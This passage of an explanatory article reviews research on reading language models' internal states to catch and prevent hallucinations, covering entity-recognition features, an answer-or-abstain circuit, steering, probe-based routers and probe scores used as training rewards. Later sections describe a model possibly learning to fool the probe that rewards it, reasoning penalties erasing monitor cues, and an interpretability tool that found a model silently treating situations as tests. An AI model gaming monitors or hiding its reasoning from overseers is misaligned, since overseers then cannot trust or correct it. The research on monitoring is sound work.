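Comparing the answer with the reasoning would not have caught this error, because 27 follows from the wrong steps. Yu and colleagues treat steps that users can't see as unknown rather than error-free. A company can still run a streaming detector on reasoning it hides, but its users can't inspect or reproduce the result.

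Even a full trace may become less useful as developers try to reduce the compute used for reasoning. The survey reports that penalizing long reasoning during training can remove the cues that monitors rely on, with little loss of accuracy.

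## Can internal signals prevent errors as well as flag them?

When a detector flags a wrong date, a person or another program still has to deal with it. A developer could instead use internal signals to change the outcome, by steering the model's hidden states toward abstention, sending doubtful questions to a slower method, or training the model with a probe's score as the reward. A signal that merely accompanies errors is enough for detection, but steering requires one that helps cause them, because otherwise changing the signal would not change the answer.

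### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, its coefficient a measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training keeps most coefficients at zero, which makes each direction, or feature, more likely to correspond to something a person can name.

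The researchers asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active only on known names or only on unknown ones in all four categories. One feature responded to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to the made-up player "Wilson Brown", to "Turquoise Submarine" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

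To find out whether these features affect the output, Ferrando and colleagues asked 100 questions about unknown names and added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and of the user's message:

h_new = h + αd

Raising the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refuse almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could output it, made refusals much rarer. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

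The unknown-name feature therefore helps cause abstention. It also interferes with recall, because it reduces the attention that later parts of the model give to the name. But α was large, about twice the length of the hidden state. If d is at right angles to h, αd makes up 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the new state's squared length. Adding the same vector made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. A developer who added it for every question would probably get a model that abstains on nearly everything.

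Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" pathway is active by default for any question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. Claude therefore says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude fairly consistently answered that he plays chess.

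The same suppression can happen without any intervention if Claude recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less well-known researcher. Suppressing the known-answer features strongly enough made it decline the Karpathy question too. But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, so these features are only part of the mechanism. A safeguard that checked only whether a name is familiar would miss invented details about famous people.

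### How a model commits to an answer

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering and abstaining more generally. Just before a model wrote its first token, they took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". If this margin is positive, the model is about to answer. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time.

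The margin is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and from a processing block in each layer. If early parts contribute +5 and late parts contribute −3, toward abstaining, the margin is +2 and the model still answers. Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in all ten models. Contributions toward answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, and the remaining layers shifted the margin back toward abstaining, often by too little to reverse the decision.

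To find the parts responsible, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to either open or close every gate. They labeled parts whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close "commitment-promoting", and parts whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open "abstention-promoting". Together these make up the circuit, typically about 5% of all parts.

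Switching parts off shows that these labels are too simple. Without the abstention parts, models switched from abstaining to answering in 17.1% of cases and the other way in 7.8%, as expected. Removing the commitment parts also made models answer more often, although their label predicts the opposite: 31.7% switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with AUROC falling by 0.17 on average. The commitment parts therefore seem both to push models toward answering and to carry information about whether a question has an answer.

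### When a misleading word decides the answer

A model can also store the relevant facts and still choose the wrong answer because one term in the question points to it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with an act called All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Both musicians recorded for Warner Bros., but the researchers suggest that training text links the label more closely to Clapton.

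To measure a word's influence, they replaced its embedding, the list of numbers with which it enters the model, by an average embedding and left the rest of the question unchanged. They then compared two margins:

u = m(full question) − m(question without the word)

where m is the average log-probability per token of the wrong answer minus that of the right one. In questions about scientists, neutralizing one keyword changed the margin by 0.45 on average when the model had answered wrongly and 0.50 when it had answered correctly. A change of 0.45 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' per-token probabilities by e^0.45, or about 1.6. Since single words matter about as much in right answers as in wrong ones, a strong influence is not in itself a sign of error.

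Tong and colleagues also tested where these associations come from. They trained three models further on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people and varied how much more often one association appeared than another. From the lowest imbalance to the highest, the models' preference for the more frequent association rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3. Repetition in training can therefore shift an answer, but the size of the shift varies widely between models.

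Removing the most influential word from a question and asking again often corrects a wrong answer, but the model tends to become undecided if its first answer was right. A detector based on this difference had an AUROC of 0.91 on questions whose facts the model knew. The detector needs two candidate answers to compare, so it suits a choice between two musicians better than an open question about a birthday. A product can't return the second answer every time, because the removed word may state a condition that the answer has to meet.

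### Steering and its side effects

A developer who wants to steer a model toward the truth would usually:

1. record hidden states for true and false answers
2. compute a direction that separates them, from a probe's weights or from the difference between the two averages
3. choose the layers and a strength α on a separate set of questions
4. add α times the direction to the hidden states while the model writes
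5. measure how many answers are right, wrong and withheld, and whether the text still reads well

Step 5 has to examine the text rather than the probe's score, because subtracting the probe's weights from the hidden state always lowers the score, even if the model still writes the same wrong date. For example, a probe with weights w = (0.8, −0.5) and constant −1 gives the hidden state (2, −1) a 75% chance of belonging to a wrong answer. Subtracting w once changes the state to (1.2, −0.5) and lowers this chance to 55%. Subtracting it again changes the state to (0.4, 0) and lowers the chance to 34%.

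Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Inference-Time Intervention, in 2023. They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA models, picked the heads that best separated true from false answers, and shifted the output of those heads at every token. This raised the TruthfulQA truthfulness score of Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also found a tradeoff between truthfulness and helpfulness as the intervention gets stronger.

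Nguyen and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they multiplied the output of the circuit's parts by up to 3. This is also steering, but each part supplies its own direction for each question. They also trained a small classifier that uses the parts' contributions to decide whether the model should answer, without changing the hidden states. The table shows averages across the ten models.

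| Percent | Answers an unanswerable question | Abstains on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| Abstention parts amplified | 19.7 | 41.5 |
| Commitment parts amplified | 41.8 | 21.0 |
| Classifier, no steering | about 24.5 | 12.7 |

Amplifying the abstention parts prevented about 10 unsupported answers per 100 unanswerable questions and caused about 10 needless abstentions per 100 answerable ones. If all the answers withheld by needless abstentions would have been right, the net score improves only when at least 49% of users' questions are unanswerable. If only three quarters would have been right, each needless abstention lowers the score by just half a point on average (0.75 − 0.25), and the threshold is about 32%. Few products are likely to receive so many unanswerable questions.

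The models still answered some unanswerable questions when the researchers multiplied the abstention parts' output by 100, and multiplying it by 1,000 gave nearly identical results. Each layer rescales the hidden state before using it, so once one contribution is much larger than the others, increasing it further changes almost nothing.

The classifier did better than steering because it can treat each question differently. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin. The 24.5 in the table follows from these figures, which imply equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, while unsupported answers fell by only about 5 points.

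This may not require knowing the circuit. HaMI, a detector that reads whole hidden states, chose correctly about 79% of the time. MERA, an existing steering method, chose correctly 61% of the time in the same tests, which was worse than leaving the model alone. MERA's designers did not run this comparison. All these figures exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, which Nguyen and colleagues did not study.

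### Sending doubtful questions to a slower method

A system can also use the hidden states, without changing them, to decide how to answer a question. In a router, a probe scores the question as the model starts to reply. If the score is high, the user gets that reply. Otherwise the system passes the question to something slower, such as a larger model, a web search or the same model with reasoning switched on.

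In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a router of this kind. Their probe, which shares only its name with the DRIFT probe in *PARALLAX*, is a small network that reads the hidden states of the question's tokens at a single middle layer. To train it, they had GPT-4o label the model's answers as right or wrong.

| AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
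|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, question only | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| DRIFT, question and answer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

These scores use the best layer for each dataset. With one fixed layer and a probe trained on a different dataset, most scores for the question alone were between 0.72 and 0.88, so this probe transferred much better than many others.

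Bhatnagar and colleagues estimate that the probe uses less than 0.1% of the computation for one token. That seems right for their smallest design, whose 3 million weights are 0.04% of the model's 7 billion. But the version in the main tests has at least 4 million weights and processes every token of the question, so a 20-token question would take roughly 1%. Both amounts are negligible compared with the computation needed to sample ten answers.

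The accuracy figures are harder to accept because the paper reports two different baselines for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. In one place, the model gets 85.7% of questions right, rising to 95.6% if the probe rejects the most doubtful 40%. Elsewhere, it gets only 56.7% right. The table's last column estimates the probe's effect from the lower figure and the probe's AUROC of 0.87, assuming that its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

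| Share of questions answered | Reported accuracy (%) | Estimate from 56.7% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.7 | 57 |
| 80% | 91.6 | 68 |
| 60% | 95.6 | 80 |
| 40% | 97.7 | 89 |

By this estimate, a router that answers 60 of 100 questions immediately would get 48 of them right. The small model would have got about 9 of the other 40 right, for a total of about 57. If the slower method gets 24 of those 40 right instead, the total rises to 72. The gain depends on how well the slower method does on questions the small model tends to get wrong, and the paper reports no test of a second method on those questions.

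Routing could be particularly useful for reasoning models, because thinking corrects some answers and spoils others. A router could keep the direct answer when the probe rates it highly and switch on thinking only for the rest. This would help if most of the answers that thinking spoils are ones the probe rates highly, which researchers could check with existing data. However, a router can't help with confident mistakes. Bhatnagar and colleagues say their probe can't detect errors learned from false training data or logical errors made during reasoning.

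### Using a probe's score as a training reward

Unlike a router, which runs for every question, training changes the model once. Reinforcement learning against hallucination requires judging each answer, and having a large model look up every claim on the web is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes when training Google's Gemma 3 12B. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

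The model writes a long answer. One probe marks each factual claim in it, and a second probe estimates the chance that the claim is false. When that chance is high, the model gets a separate prompt and must keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward combines these scores with ratings for clarity and relevance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the probes' training labels.

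Prasad and colleagues report that hallucinations fell by 58% with the complete system, which writes 32 versions of each correction and uses the probes to pick one. The reduction has three sources.

| Source | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Earlier corrections in the text make the rest more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections resolve false claims | 13 |

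Only the first 10 points would remain if a developer released the trained model without the probes. The model made 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so those points do not come from saying less. The 35 points come from inserting each correction into the answer before the model continues, which seems to act much like an instruction to be careful. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, had about 31% fewer hallucinations. A system prompt that asks for caution would be a useful comparison, since it is much simpler to add.

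The probe that judges claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, but in use the monitor caught only 56 of every 100 false claims, and 15% of its flags were wrong. The model corrected about 12 of those 56 claims, properly retracted about 20 and mishandled the other 24. Repeated corrections also occasionally made the text degenerate, and the average reduction does not reflect this loss of fluency.

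The probes made the training affordable. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Choosing the best of 256 corrections by probe score also gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing by Gemma's own written grades from 1 to 10.

A model trained against a probe may learn to lower the probe's error score without becoming more accurate, as can also happen with steering. If the probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, the model can raise its reward by shifting those states while writing the same words. The probe could then also stop working as an error detector.

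Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the text through a frozen copy of the original model and applying the reward probes to the copy's hidden states. The model in training can then affect the reward only through what it writes. It could still learn wordings that mislead the frozen copy, but the results show no clear sign of this. Gemini found fewer false claims after training, and the reward probes chose corrections about as well using the trained model's hidden states as using the original's.

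The test has two weaknesses. First, Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so the model could appear to improve by learning to write false claims that Gemini accepts, although the researchers also checked labels by hand. Second, training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training. Researchers could test this by training much longer and having people, or a different model with search, check the claims at regular intervals.

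### Internal monitors in use

Some of Anthropic's production monitors are based on tools that translate its models' internal activity into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which favors informative descriptions. It does not directly reward true or readable ones, so a description could contain invented details, and they therefore checked their findings with other methods. Before Claude Opus 4.6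 was released, the tool helped them find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

That example is typical of what Anthropic wants from these tools. The uses Lindsey lists are catching misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted actions, such as cyberattacks on real systems. These tools are increasingly needed because models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

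Monitoring for misconduct differs from catching factual errors, since a model can state a wrong birthday without any hidden intention. The routing, steering and training results above come from research on open models and do not establish that any commercial chatbot uses hidden states to hold back false answers. A company could run such a filter without announcing it, so it is unknown whether any does.
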